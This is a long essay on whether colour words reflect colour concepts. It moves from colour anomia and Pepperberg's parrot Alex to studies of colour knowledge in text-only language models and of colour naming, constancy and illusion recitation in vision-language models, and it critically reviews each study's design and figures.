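In *colour anomia*, brain damage leaves a person unable to name colours that they can still match. Norman Geschwind and Michael Fusillo described a well-known case in 1966. *Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming* (Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues, 2019) describes a more recent patient, RDS, who had great difficulty naming the colours he saw after a stroke, although he was better with black, white and grey.

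RDS could still name objects and faces, so he didn't have a general naming problem. He also still knew his colour words, since he could list them and say which ones went with which objects. Brain scans showed that the stroke had damaged colour regions on the left side of his brain and disconnected the matching regions on the right from the language system.

Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues tested whether he could still put colours into categories, which takes more than telling shades apart. Someone who categorises colours treats light green and dark green as the same sort of colour, and green and blue as different sorts. The researchers found that this ability was relatively well preserved.

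RDS would fail a reliability test that asked him to name colours, but he could pass much of the inference test in words and do many colour tasks that didn't require a name. If his doctors had only asked him to name colours, they would have badly underestimated what he knew.

RDS's case seems to support Price, who thought recognition doesn't depend on words. But RDS had learned colour words long before his stroke, and learning them may have helped form his categories. So Sellars could accept that an adult can recognise green without being able to produce the word.

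Semantic dementia gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean. *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming of secondary but not primary colours* describes patients with the disease who could tell similar shades apart but had trouble grouping different shades into categories. They could still name red, green, blue and yellow, but were worse at naming secondary colours. Seeing small differences between colours is therefore not enough to categorise them, and a model that detects small differences in pixel values doesn't necessarily have colour categories.

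### Alex the parrot

Brandom's imagined parrot can say only "That's red". Alex, a real African grey parrot, learned to label more than 80 objects in English and to answer questions about their colour, shape and number. In *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, Pepperberg (1987) tested whether he could also compare objects.

A tester showed Alex two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" The right answer was "colour", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for material. For a red wooden square and a blue wooden square, the right answer to "What's different?" was "colour", not "red" or "blue". Guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. With familiar kinds of objects in new pairs, Alex was right on the first try for 69 of 99 pairs (70%). With pairs that included unfamiliar objects or combinations, he was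 right for 79 of 96 (82%), even though some had colours he couldn't name, such as pink. Pepperberg suggested that he paid more attention to the new objects because he received them as rewards.

In these pairs, either one property was the same and the other two were different, or the reverse, so Alex could have ignored the question and named the property that stood out. To check this, Pepperberg mixed in questions such as "What's same?" about a yellow and a blue wooden triangle. Here "shape" and "mah-mah" (material) were both right, but naming the property that stood out would have led him to say "colour". Alex's first answer was right in 49 of 55 such trials (89%), compared with the two-thirds expected from random guessing.

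Alex might also have picked up cues from people. The testers had never trained him on this task, and the main trainer sat with her back to him, where she couldn't see the objects, and repeated aloud what she heard. These controls were incomplete because the testers knew the right answers. But in about 1 in 20 trials, a tester mistakenly scolded Alex for a correct answer, and he repeated it. A bird that was only following the tester's reactions would probably have changed its answer.

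Pepperberg's totals for the familiar and unfamiliar pairs imply that Alex corrected all 47 of his wrong first answers on the next try. Guessing between the two remaining answers would have worked about half the time. Alex gave way to justified correction and held out against mistaken correction, which is close to the pattern that would suggest a model was responding to reasons instead of pressure. This isn't conclusive, because he may have made his first errors through inattention and then looked again, or the testers may have given him clues. When he repeated a right answer, he may only have been repeating the kind of response that usually earned a reward.

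Alex met some of the demands that Brandom's imagined parrot fails. He used "colour" for greens, blues and even pinks, and he kept it separate from shape and material, so the word had connections for him that "red" doesn't have for Brandom's parrot. But he worked out his answers from objects in front of him, whereas the inferences Brandom has in mind lead from one claim to another. Pepperberg's experiment didn't include a closer test, which would be to tell Alex, with no objects in sight, that one key is green and another is blue, and then ask him what is different.

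In a follow-up, *Comprehension of "absence" by an African Grey parrot* (1988), Alex learned to answer "none" when nothing was the same or nothing was different. With pairs of familiar objects, he was right 81 to 84% of the time. This was a useful addition to what he could say, but it isn't withholding in the sense of the tie shop, because "none" was the correct answer. These experiments didn't test whether he would withhold an answer under coloured light, or whether he knew when to trust his own colour words.

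Brandom also thinks others must treat a speaker as answerable for what they say, and Alex's trainers partly did. They told him when he was wrong and asked again. They also treated his "What color?" as a real question, which is how he learned "orange" from a carrot and "gray" from his own reflection. Pepperberg left open whether he meant it as a question. The trainers could have done all this just because it was a good way to teach him.

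### Using these designs on models

Researchers could easily adapt Pepperberg's check for the shortcut by showing a model two objects, asking which property they share, and including pairs for which the most noticeable property is the wrong answer. They could also use colours without common names. Pepperberg knew what Alex had been taught, but a model's training data may include millions of pictures and many published tests, so it is harder to be sure that a test is new to the model. Using invented objects and newly made images reduces this problem.

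Wagner and colleagues' experiments suggest testing each colour word in both directions, by asking a model to name a patch and to choose the patch that matches a name. Researchers should also correct for chance, as Wagner and colleagues did, because a model that says "blue" very often will be right about many blue things. They should use a separate conversation each time they repeat a question. Otherwise the model can copy its earlier answer, and its consistency will show little about how it uses the word.

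RDS's case is another reason to include tasks that don't require a colour word, such as giving the letter of the odd one out among three labelled patches. Such a task wouldn't separate categorising from naming as cleanly as the stroke that impaired RDS's colour naming, because a model might still compute the colour words before choosing a letter.

The studies of blind people need the most care when applied to language models. Kim and colleagues could treat poor knowledge of animal colours as evidence of inference from kind because people don't remember everything they hear. A text-only model's training data may contain "pink flamingo" thousands of times, so its answers about animal colours could be among its most accurate. Its answers about invented objects would then be better evidence of inference.

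Blind people have other senses, handle objects and talk with sighted people. They know from experience what it is for an object to have a property such as warmth or roughness, and this may help them understand what sort of property a colour is. They show that people can learn a great deal about colour without sight, but not that they could have learned it from text alone.

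## Colour knowledge in models trained only on text

Text-only models show more clearly than blind people do how much text alone can teach about colour. They are trained without pictures, on text that includes colour words and colour codes, the strings of digits that specify colours on web pages. If such a model knows that red is more like orange than like blue, it learned this from text.

Most of the research dates from before 2025 and used models that are now old. An old model's success still shows that text was enough, but its failure is weaker evidence because a newer model might succeed. Leading models now learn from images too, so researchers who need a text-only model must use an older or smaller one.

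### Comparing two patterns of similarity

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, asked whether a model's vectors for colour words are arranged like the colours themselves. They compared 18 colour terms, using 330 colour chips that 51 speakers of American English had named. They represented the colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

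A small example with invented numbers shows how such a comparison works.

| Pair | Difference for people | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 2 | 1 |
| red and blue | 6 | 5 |
| orange and blue | 7 | 4 |

We take the rows two at a time and check whether both columns put them in the same order. Both columns make red and orange the closest pair, which gives two agreements. They disagree about which of the other two pairs is further apart. A common measure, Kendall's τ, is

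τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons = (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33.

The correlation is 1 if the columns always agree and about 0 if they are unrelated. Abdou and colleagues' best result was 0.33, which means that about two in three comparisons agreed, compared with one in two by chance. The match was no longer significant when they shuffled the colours, so the pattern in the models was real but weak.

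Most people describe colours with phrases as well as single words like "red". *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2023) used 953,522 colours that visitors to a website had named, with names such as "mysterious skyscape". The models' vectors matched the colours poorly, and the match got worse as the names became more subjective. FastText, a much simpler system that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, was a strong competitor, as it had been for Abdou and colleagues. So learning whatever colour structure these vectors have doesn't require an elaborate model.

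The models did better when Loyola and colleagues asked them to fill in a missing comparison, for example whether "rotten meat red" is darker or lighter than "ripe red pepper". Each model ranked 81 comparatives, scoring 1 if the right one came first, ½ if it came second, and so on. On a sample of yellows, average scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. This task is closer to the inference test than a correlation is, because a speaker can claim and defend that one colour is darker than another. But a model could gain points by favouring common comparatives such as "darker", so it's hard to know how much of the score reflects knowledge of the colours.

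*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), by the same three researchers, examined the same question in five newer text-only models, using colour descriptions in ten languages and a different measure, on which 1 is a perfect match. For samples of 122 English descriptions, the models' best layers scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and their last layers between 0.08 and 0.17. Peak scores were three to four times as high for descriptions with a basic colour word, like "bright red", as for those without one, like "dull teal".

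In three of the five models, the word vectors matched these samples best before the first layer had processed them. The models also arranged colours similarly in different languages, especially in the early layers. The researchers conclude that text-only models learn how languages organise colour words, but only weakly learn how colours look. That seems right, although the drop in the last layers may just reflect their role in choosing the next word.

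They also trained simple classifiers to tell warm colours from cool ones using the models' activations, and the best was 96.7% accurate. But most of the English descriptions contained a basic colour word, so a classifier could do well by sorting "red" and "orange" from "blue" and "green". The researchers' claim that layers with a better match to CIELAB do better on colour tasks also has little support, since only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they calculated were significant.

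### Matching colours without their names

All these comparisons assume that the model's "red" corresponds to people's red. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) tried to work out which colours correspond using only the similarities between colours.

In the example above, we can hide the model's colour words and call its three items A, B and C. A and B differ by 1, A and C by 5, and B and C by 4. We then look for the pairing with people's colours that gives the smallest total of squared gaps between the two sets of differences. Pairing A with red, B with orange and C with blue gives (2 − 1)² + (6 − 5)² + (7 − 4)² = 11. Pairing A with orange and B with red instead gives 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, the lowest possible total. A was the model's "red", so the method gets blue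 right but swaps red and orange.

For larger sets of colours, Kawakita and colleagues had a computer search for the weights Γ that minimise

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D′*ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

Here *D*ᵢⱼ is the difference between colours *i* and *j* for people, *D′*ₖₗ is the difference between items *k* and *l* for the model, and Γᵢₖ is how strongly the solution pairs colour *i* with item *k*.

The researchers had similarity ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red–green colour blindness. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the same colours, identified by codes. As a control, they calculated the distances between the colours in CIELAB and in RGB, the space of red, green and blue values that computers use.

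| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Guessing would match about 1% of the colours correctly. CIELAB's correlation was nearly as high as GPT-4's, but almost none of its colours were matched to the right partner, so a high correlation doesn't establish which colours correspond.

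GPT-4's result is remarkable, but the model had also learned from images. GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, matched 11 of 93 colours, though many of its errors were near misses. A low matching rate doesn't mean that someone lacks colour concepts. Colour-blind people have them, yet their ratings matched those of people with typical vision for only 7.5% of colours.

The method can also fail when the two patterns fit perfectly. Suppose there were only four colours, arranged in a square in the order red, yellow, green, blue. Neighbours differ by 1 and opposite corners by 2. If we give the square a quarter turn, so that red takes yellow's place, every distance stays the same. There are four such positions, and four more if we flip the square over, so eight pairings fit perfectly and only one is right. Comparing the colours by name wouldn't help, because a speaker who used every colour word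 for the next colour round the square would produce the same table of differences.

The similarities people actually see between colours are less regular. A dark yellow looks brown, while a dark blue still looks blue. Irregularities like this let the method match so many of GPT-4's colours.

We still can't tell from an irregular pattern what the model's words are about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) treats the colour studies as evidence that models have internal states that mirror the structure of colours. But Goldstein and Levinstein concede that several networks of physical properties can share the same structure, so it doesn't determine which of them the states refer to. They think that would have to depend on other conditions, such as causal links or a history of selection. A text-only model's causal links to blue things all run through what people have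 written.

### Learning new colour codes from examples

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) asked whether a text-only model, given a few examples, could connect its colour words to something outside ordinary text. They tested GPT-3 and four smaller models.

Each prompt listed RGB codes with their names, such as (255, 0, 0) for red, and ended with a code that the model had to name. The examples were the three primary colours, the three secondary colours and 57 others from one region of colour space, such as shades of red. The test colours, such as navy blue, came from outside that region. The full set had 367 colours.

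To check whether GPT-3 had memorised a table of colour codes from the web, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space. Every name got a new code, so a memorised table would not help, but the distances between colours stayed the same. In another version, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the structure.

| Colour space | First answer right | One of three answers right |
|---|---|---|
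| Original | 23% | 34% |
| Rotated | 21% | 36% |
| Random | 11% | 13% |

None of the smaller models got more than 11% of its first answers right. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that GPT-3 did equally well in the rotated space because it had learned the structure of colour space from text and could work out a new colour's position from the positions of the others.

Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Patel and Pavlick accepted part of a name as correct, such as "red" for "deep tuscan red", and every prompt contained the codes for the six main colours. A model could therefore answer "blue" for navy blue by picking the numerically closest of those six codes. This requires only the ability to compare numbers, not knowledge of colours, and it would work just as well in the rotated space but fail in the random one.

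Patel and Pavlick also scored the answers with only exact names counted as correct. The scores were lower but followed the same pattern. This is better evidence, because to answer "navy blue" when that name isn't among the examples, the model has to use something it learned from text, such as that navy is a dark blue. GPT-3's wrong answers were often reasonable too, like "wine" for dark red.

### Whether naming a code is a report

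Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, also used codes in place of colours. They wrote each colour as a hex code, which gives its red, green and blue values as three two-digit base-16 numbers. Pure blue, for example, is #0000FF.

Marjieh and colleagues showed GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three human similarity ratings, then asked them to rate each pair of 14 colours ten times. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.84, and the other models' at above 0.6. The human colour ratings came from an older published study, so the models' training data might have included them. But GPT-4's correlation was even higher (0.92) for musical pitch, for which the researchers had collected new ratings.

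They then replaced the codes with other inputs. GPT-4's correlation was 0.79 with colour names, 0.77 with pictures of the colours, and 0.53 with lists of words that 17 people associated with them. So GPT-4 didn't need to do arithmetic on the codes to produce good ratings, and seeing the colours gave it no advantage.

In a second experiment, the models chose one of 15 names for each of 330 colour codes, in English and in Russian. Marjieh and colleagues compared the models' groups of colours with those of 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers, using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. In English, GPT-4 scored 0.59, GPT-3.5 0.50 and GPT-3 0.39, while people in an earlier laboratory study scored about 0.74. GPT-4 overused "turquoise", its main choice for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people. In Russian, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used separate words for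 light and dark blue, as Russian speakers do.

When a model answers "blue" to #0000FF, it may only be translating. People who build web pages use both expressions for the same colour, so a model can learn to replace one with the other. A result from Marjieh and colleagues supports this explanation. When they gave GPT-4 the colours as CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes, its similarity ratings stayed about as good but its naming got worse. They suspect that GPT-4 had learned to name colours mostly from hex codes in web pages.

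Translation is less likely to explain answers about a code that rarely appears with a name, and it can't explain exact answers in Patel and Pavlick's rotated space, where the codes had new meanings. A person doing that task would probably infer the answer from the examples. It's harder to say whether GPT-3 did, because a long calculation isn't necessarily an inference in Brandom's sense. GPT-4 explained many of its similarity ratings by mentioning hue or brightness, but an explanation given after an answer doesn't show how the model reached that answer.

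The answer might still seem to be a possible report, because a picture also reaches a model as numbers. Why could "blue" be a report when the numbers come from pixels, but not when someone types them?

A model could respond to an object's colour even if it received that colour as a numerical code. Suppose we connected a text-only model to a colour sensor on a conveyor belt, so that it received a code whenever a piece of fruit went past. If a blue strawberry passed and the model said "that one's blue" without inferring this from other claims, it would be responding to the strawberry, and might be reporting on it. Brandom's physicist similarly reports a particle after seeing only its trail. But in these experiments, researchers chose the codes and typed them in. No blue object had to be present, and the model's answer was about which colour a code stands for, which makes it at most a report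 about the code.

### Colour metaphors

Researchers can also learn what text leaves out by asking about colours that things don't literally have. In a 2025 study, Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with colour-seeing adults, colour-blind adults and painters. They summarise the study in the Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*.

Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* compared the colour associations of GPT-3.5 with those of more than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 with colour blindness. The men and the model chose one of 12 colours for words such as "math", "shame" and the invented word "gricker", and GPT-3.5 answered each question over 100 times. For each word, around 20 to 40% of people chose the same colour, compared with 8% by chance. GPT-3.5 was also consistent, but its choices often differed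 from people's. Like people, it chose blue for "math", but it mostly chose green for "gricker", where people most often chose grey.

Colour-blind and colour-seeing people gave answers more like each other's than like GPT-3.5's. In AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argues that colour-blind people can't be relying only on the statistics of language, because then their answers should have been closer to the model's. This is some evidence that experience matters, but people also hear much less language than models are trained on, hear it mostly in conversation, and share schools, clothes and toys with the people around them. Any of these differences could also explain the result. People blind from birth would have been a better comparison, since most colour-blind people still see some colours.

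GPT-3.5 had more trouble when the researchers asked it to reverse its associations. People most often chose pink as the opposite of "math", but the model most often chose purple. It's not clear that either answer is right, so this isn't a good test of whether the model can draw inferences about colours. The model also had difficulty with new metaphors such as "the meeting made him burgundy", according to an account of the study by USC Chan, the occupational science division at the University of Southern California. This difficulty is more relevant, because understanding the sentence requires going from burgundy to red, and from a red face to anger or embarrassment.

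People, especially painters, were also more likely than the model to explain their answers by referring to experience. But a model with no experiences would be wrong to say it remembered mixing a certain red, so the lack of such explanations doesn't show that the model fails to understand colour words.

GPT-3.5 matched people poorly, but later models may do better. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 how strongly various concepts go with each of 71 colours, and its ratings correlated strongly with people's. GPT-4 had also learned from images, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from those or from better use of text.

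### What these models can tell us about the tests

The most useful results for the inference test are those in which a model had to go beyond similarity. The results on the missing comparatives and on the exact names in the rotated space come closest. They suggest that text can teach some of the connections the test requires, as one would expect if Simonelli is right that inferences can be enough for a concept. But they cover only a small part of what follows from a colour claim.

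A more direct test would use a new word. Researchers could tell a text-only model that "dax" is a shade between navy and black and then ask whether a dax car is darker than a sky-blue one, whether it could also be yellow all over, and whether someone who asked for a pale car should be happy with it. A model that answered many such questions correctly would have done more than remember which words occur together.

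No result of this kind can provide evidence on the source test for images, because a text-only model receives no images. Even if the text-only model drew every inference about "blue" correctly, a vision-language model built from it could still report colours without using the pixels.

The success of text-only models makes vision-language models harder to test. If a vision-language model labels a strawberry blue and correctly describes it as darker than the sky, the second description may not depend on the picture.

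## Colour-naming experiments with images, unusual lighting and illusions

The simplest way to test whether a vision-language model names colours reliably is to show it images of a single colour. The model then has to name the colour from the pixels alone, without being influenced by a familiar object, such as a strawberry that suggests "red", or misled by the lighting in a scene.

### Naming plain patches

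In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed models patches of 957 colours, which came originally from an online survey of colour names, and asked "What would you call this color?" 100 times for each patch. Their summary mentions five models, but the results cover six, all open models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

All the models used the same 21 colour terms, such as "green", "blue" and "pink", and these made up 67.7% of all answers. Two of the models used hardly any others. Qwen2.5 and JanusPro used other terms in about half of their answers, mostly by adding words like "light" and "dark".

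To compare the models with people, the researchers used 330 standard colour chips from a classic study of colour words. On the 111 chips that people name most consistently, the models gave the human name 83 to 100% of the time. On all 330, they agreed with human naming only 64 to 83% of the time. The drop may be partly because, for the full set, the researchers compared the models with two computer simulations of human naming instead of people's own answers. They also allowed only one-word answers, so a model couldn't call a chip "blue-green" even if most people would.

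The models differed a lot in how consistently they named colours. GLM4.1V had 24 colour names that it gave to at least one patch on all 100 attempts, while Qwen2.5 had two. A model also scores lower on this measure if it alternates between "blue" and "light blue" for the same patch, so Qwen2.5's low score doesn't mean that it confused blue with red.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine other languages. The models shared 22 terms in Chinese but only 6 to 13 in most of the others, and Spanish had about twice as many as French or Italian. The researchers attribute these differences to uneven training data, which is plausible because related languages would otherwise have similar totals. But a term only counts if every model uses it, so one model with poor French shortens the French list.

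Two further experiments show that a model's choice of colour word depends on more than the colour itself. When the researchers put the same 957 colours on three-dimensional objects, the names changed with the object. When they compared four sizes of one model, which differed only in their language model component, the colour vocabulary also changed. A model's score on plain patches therefore may not predict how well it will name the colour of a tie or a strawberry.

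Differences between models and people may also arise in the image encoder. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) studied eleven encoders without a language model to produce answers. People's colour categories overlap, so a turquoise can be partly blue and partly green. Igali and Shamoi therefore used a description of human colour naming, based on a survey of 2,496 people, that gives each colour a degree of membership in each of 86 categories. They checked whether pairs of colour chips that differ in these memberships also have different vectors in the encoder.

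An encoder could do well on this check just by keeping similar colours close together. To find out whether it also matched the human categories, the researchers used a partial correlation, which removes the part of the agreement that ordinary colour distance explains:

*r* = (*r*ₑₕ − *r*ₑd *r*ₕd) / √((1 − *r*ₑd²)(1 − *r*ₕd²)).

Here *e* stands for the encoder's differences, *h* for the differences in human memberships and *d* for colour distance. If *e* correlates at 0.6 with both *h* and *d*, and *h* and *d* correlate at 0.7 with each other, then *r* is (0.6 − 0.42) / √(0.64 × 0.51), or about 0.32, which is roughly half the original correlation between *e* and *h*.

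Two encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures matched people best, scoring about 0.67 before the correction and 0.46 after it. Encoders trained on pictures with captions, the kind vision-language models usually contain, scored 0.44 to 0.56 before and no more than 0.28 after. They were better in another way, because their vectors carried more information about the colour of the main object than about the background, which is more useful when someone asks about the colour of a strawberry. None of these tests measured answers about colour, and a language model might make good use of an encoder whose categories are unlike ours.

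### Using colour words with a partner

People use colour words to pick things out, and the right word depends on what else is there. Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested models on this in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, using records of a game in which one player described one of three colour patches so that a partner could find it. The researchers gave the models the patches and the players' conversation, and asked which patch the first player meant.

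The best model, the largest version of Qwen2-VL, chose correctly 87.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the human partners and a third for guessing. Even when the three colours were similar, the model was only three points behind (80.3% against 83.3%). Unlike the models, the human partners could ask questions.

Some rounds took more than matching a word to a colour. In one, the description was "orange", and two of the patches could pass for orange. A good listener works out that the speaker would have called one of them "red", and picks the other. All the LLaVA models got this wrong, but the largest Qwen model got it right.

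The models did much worse when each option was a grid of nine coloured squares. The best model scored 66.5%, while people scored 92.7%. In one round, the description "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue" referred to the grid on the left, but all eight models whose answers the researchers print chose the grid on the right. They apparently responded to the word "right" in the description instead of the colours.

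*ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026) tested how a language model revises its colour choice after feedback. The model read a description such as "faded old rose" and proposed a colour code. A program given the intended colour replied with corrections such as "Make it darker and more green", and the model tried again. Across 1,000 descriptions, three rounds of correction reduced the average distance from the intended colour from 42.33 to 22.15 on the CIELAB scale. Only 38 final guesses came within 5 units.

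Some improvement was to be expected, because each correction gives away something about the answer. The more interesting result concerns the size of the steps. Qwen3-14B put the phrases in the right order, but it typically moved about 1 unit towards red for "a little", 7 for "somewhat" and 76 for "much". If the target is 24 units redder and the partner asks for "much more red", the model goes 52 units too far and ends up more than twice as far away as it started. In general, if *v* is the change needed and *u* the change made, the squared error changes by

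|*u*|² − 2*v*·*u*.

In this case that is 76² − 2 × 24 × 76 = 2,128, so the squared error rises from 576 to 2,704, even though the model moved in the right direction. When Loyola and colleagues chose the phrase to suit the steps each model tended to take, Qwen3-14B's average error after one correction was 6.86 instead of 12.36. A second model, Gemma 4 12B, improved by a similar amount, with an error of 5.89 instead of 11.06.

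No people played this game, so we don't know how far a person would move for "much more red". The models also received colour codes rather than pictures, so the experiment tests how they use colour words and can't show whether they recognise a colour they are shown.

The patch experiments use pictures, and the better models name the colours in them accurately. This shows only that the models are reliable, since a light meter connected to a list of colour names could do just as well.

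### Right answers in misleading conditions

The withholding test requires pictures in which a colour isn't what it seems. People cope with many such situations through *colour constancy*, the ability to see a thing as having the same colour when the light changes. For example, a white wall still looks white at sunset. Most tests of models in this area record only whether the model gave the right answer, not whether it could tell that the conditions were misleading.

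Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, tested 32 models on multiple-choice questions about colour. On ordinary questions about the colours in a picture, the best model scored 82.9% and people scored 92.0%. Another set of questions used illusions, in which the surroundings make it hard to compare two colours. On these, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 50.5% and people scored 63.0%.

These illusion questions are a poor measure of withholding. Liang and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched the colours actually in the image, which lowered the human score whenever an illusion worked on someone. A program that compared the pixel values would score 100%. A model with a low score might be seeing the picture much as a person does, or it might be bad at comparing colours. The question format also gave models no way to answer that two squares look different but may be the same.

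Asking GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash to reason step by step improved their scores on most tasks but lowered them on illusions, by 6.4 and 3.2 points. After reading the answers, the researchers suspect the extra reasoning made the models focus more on the misleading surroundings. Most models did better on illusions when the researchers converted the pictures to greyscale.

ColorBench also includes a recolouring test. It shifts the colours of 493 photographs in nine ways and asks questions whose answers don't depend on colour. A model passes on a photograph only if it answers correctly for the original and all nine recoloured versions. InternVL2.5-78B passed on 86.2% of the photographs and GPT-4o on 46.2%. The test could reveal that a model no longer recognises a strawberry once it is blue, but not whether the model would call the strawberry blue.

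In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 models on three kinds of constancy, including colour constancy, mostly with photographs and videos. The models averaged 58.8% on colour and 72.3% on recognising shapes from different angles. Scores varied widely, and leading models of the time scored above 90% over the whole test. Again the researchers measured only whether answers were right, and they don't report how people did.

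A model that names colours correctly under unusual lighting might have "functional" constancy, in which its answers really stay the same when the light changes, or "correlational" constancy, which is a by-product of the pictures it learned from. With correlational constancy, a model may call a wall white under an orange lamp because most walls are white. Ties are a better test than walls because people make them in every colour.

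### Asking how a thing looks and how it is

A better design is to ask two questions about each picture. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, made 19,000 realistic images, half of them with an illusion. For each image, they asked about the colours "based on pixel values" and "based on human perception". They counted an image as an illusion only if it deceived at least three of the five people who looked at it.

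The images most like the tie shop example were photographs with a colour filter over them. In one, a baseball player's uniform looks red to people although the image has no red pixels. The table shows how LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, answered questions about such photographs before and after the researchers trained it on both kinds of question.

| Training and question | Gave the pixel colour | Gave the colour people saw |
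|---|---|---|
| Before, about pixel values | 20.0% | 67.8% |
| Before, about human perception | 19.8% | 64.6% |
| After, about pixel values | 68.0% | 24.3% |
| After, about human perception | 12.1% | 82.3% |

Before training, the wording of the question made almost no difference to LLaVA-1.5's answers. The other models in the study, which are all old now, behaved similarly. So a model could often name the colour people saw without distinguishing it from the colour in the image. After training, LLaVA-1.5 usually gave different answers when asked about "pixel values" and "human perception", which shows that even a small model can learn to do so. But it may only have learned that the two phrases call for different sorts of answer.

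Treating these two questions as "how is it?" and "how does it look?" also creates a problem. The player's uniform was presumably red before the researchers added the filter. People name the uniform's own colour despite the filter, while the pixel answer describes only the image. In Sellars's story, by contrast, the electric light misleads John about the tie's colour. A withholding test has to distinguish the pixel values, how the object looks to people, and the object's own colour.

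Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026), in *AppCon-Bench*, come closer to this with newer models, though they studied shine instead of colour. They made pictures of objects that varied in material, shape and lighting, and showed them to 420 people and 12 open models. In one task they showed two objects and asked whether the material was the same, which object looked glossier and which looked more metallic. Lighting can make one of two identical surfaces look glossier, so a correct answer can be "the same material, but the left one looks glossier", which is the same kind of answer as John's "It looks green, but take it outside and see."

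When identical materials appeared in different lighting, people reported a difference in gloss in 62.8% of their answers, and Qwen3.8-27B did so about as often. The model sometimes called two objects the same material even after saying that they differed in both gloss and metallic look.

That would be impressive if the materials were the same, but the published figure is for pairs whose materials differed. When Qwen3.8 had reported both differences in such a pair, it still answered "same" 39.5% of the time, compared with 14% for people. It may have overcorrected for the lighting, or it may just tend to answer "same". To decide, we would need to know how often it answers "same" about pairs whose materials are identical when it reports that they look different.

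Qwen3.8 and people were asked which of two objects had the same material as a third. When only the lighting changed, Qwen3.8 was about as accurate as people (79.9% against 77.3%). It was less accurate than people when the shape changed instead (74.1% against 83.1%).

Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues also placed extra objects in view, which could help as a white plate beside a tie does. They report that this helped models on the hardest fifth of the items. But they chose each model's hardest items by its earlier mistakes, and scores on such items tend to rise on a second attempt even without extra objects. Qwen3.8's overall score fell from 77.0% to 74.5%.

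### Reciting a famous illusion

In a well-known picture, a cylinder casts a shadow on a chessboard, and two squares of the same grey look very different. Many web pages show the picture and explain the illusion. A model that has learned from those pages can say that the squares look different but are the same, which sounds like an ideal answer to the withholding test. But it may have recognised the picture and repeated the explanation without comparing the squares. Mao and colleagues estimate that 60% of the images in one earlier collection of illusions were famous.

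We can detect recitation by altering the illusion. If we make one square really lighter and change nothing else, a model that recites will still output that the squares are the same. We also need a version without the shadow and the chessboard, to check whether the model can detect the difference between the two shades at all.

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 27 classic illusions of size, colour and direction. They asked 15 models about each picture twice, once whether the two things were the same and once whether they were different, and gave credit only when both answers were right. Three of the results follow, where "plain" means the pictures without the surroundings that cause the illusion.

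| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original, plain | Altered, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

All three models average about 48% on the two kinds of illusion, so an ordinary score would hide the differences between them. Sun and colleagues instead divide the drop in score from altering the illusions by the drop from altering the plain pictures. The ratio for GPT-5 is (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) ≈ 1.97, so altering the picture lowered its score about twice as much when a familiar illusion was there. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.1 is 1.01, so it may mostly have had trouble seeing the alterations.

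A person could also fail on some altered pictures. Lightening the square that looks darker may cancel the illusion and make the squares look equal. The researchers therefore measured how large a change had to be before people reliably noticed it. Many models kept giving the answer that fits the original picture well beyond that point, so recital better explains the answers of a model like GPT-5.

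It is less clear how much of this applies to colour. For Anthropic's models, the gap between plain and illusion pictures was 25.8 points for length illusions but only 2.1 for colour illusions. The colour gap was larger for Google's models (12.4 points) and the Qwen family (10.4 points).

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore what they knew and compare carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's score rose by 64 points for the altered pictures and fell by 84 for the originals. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 can see the difference once it stops relying on memory. But the scores would also change this way if GPT-5 had switched from nearly always answering "same" to mostly answering "different", whatever the picture showed.

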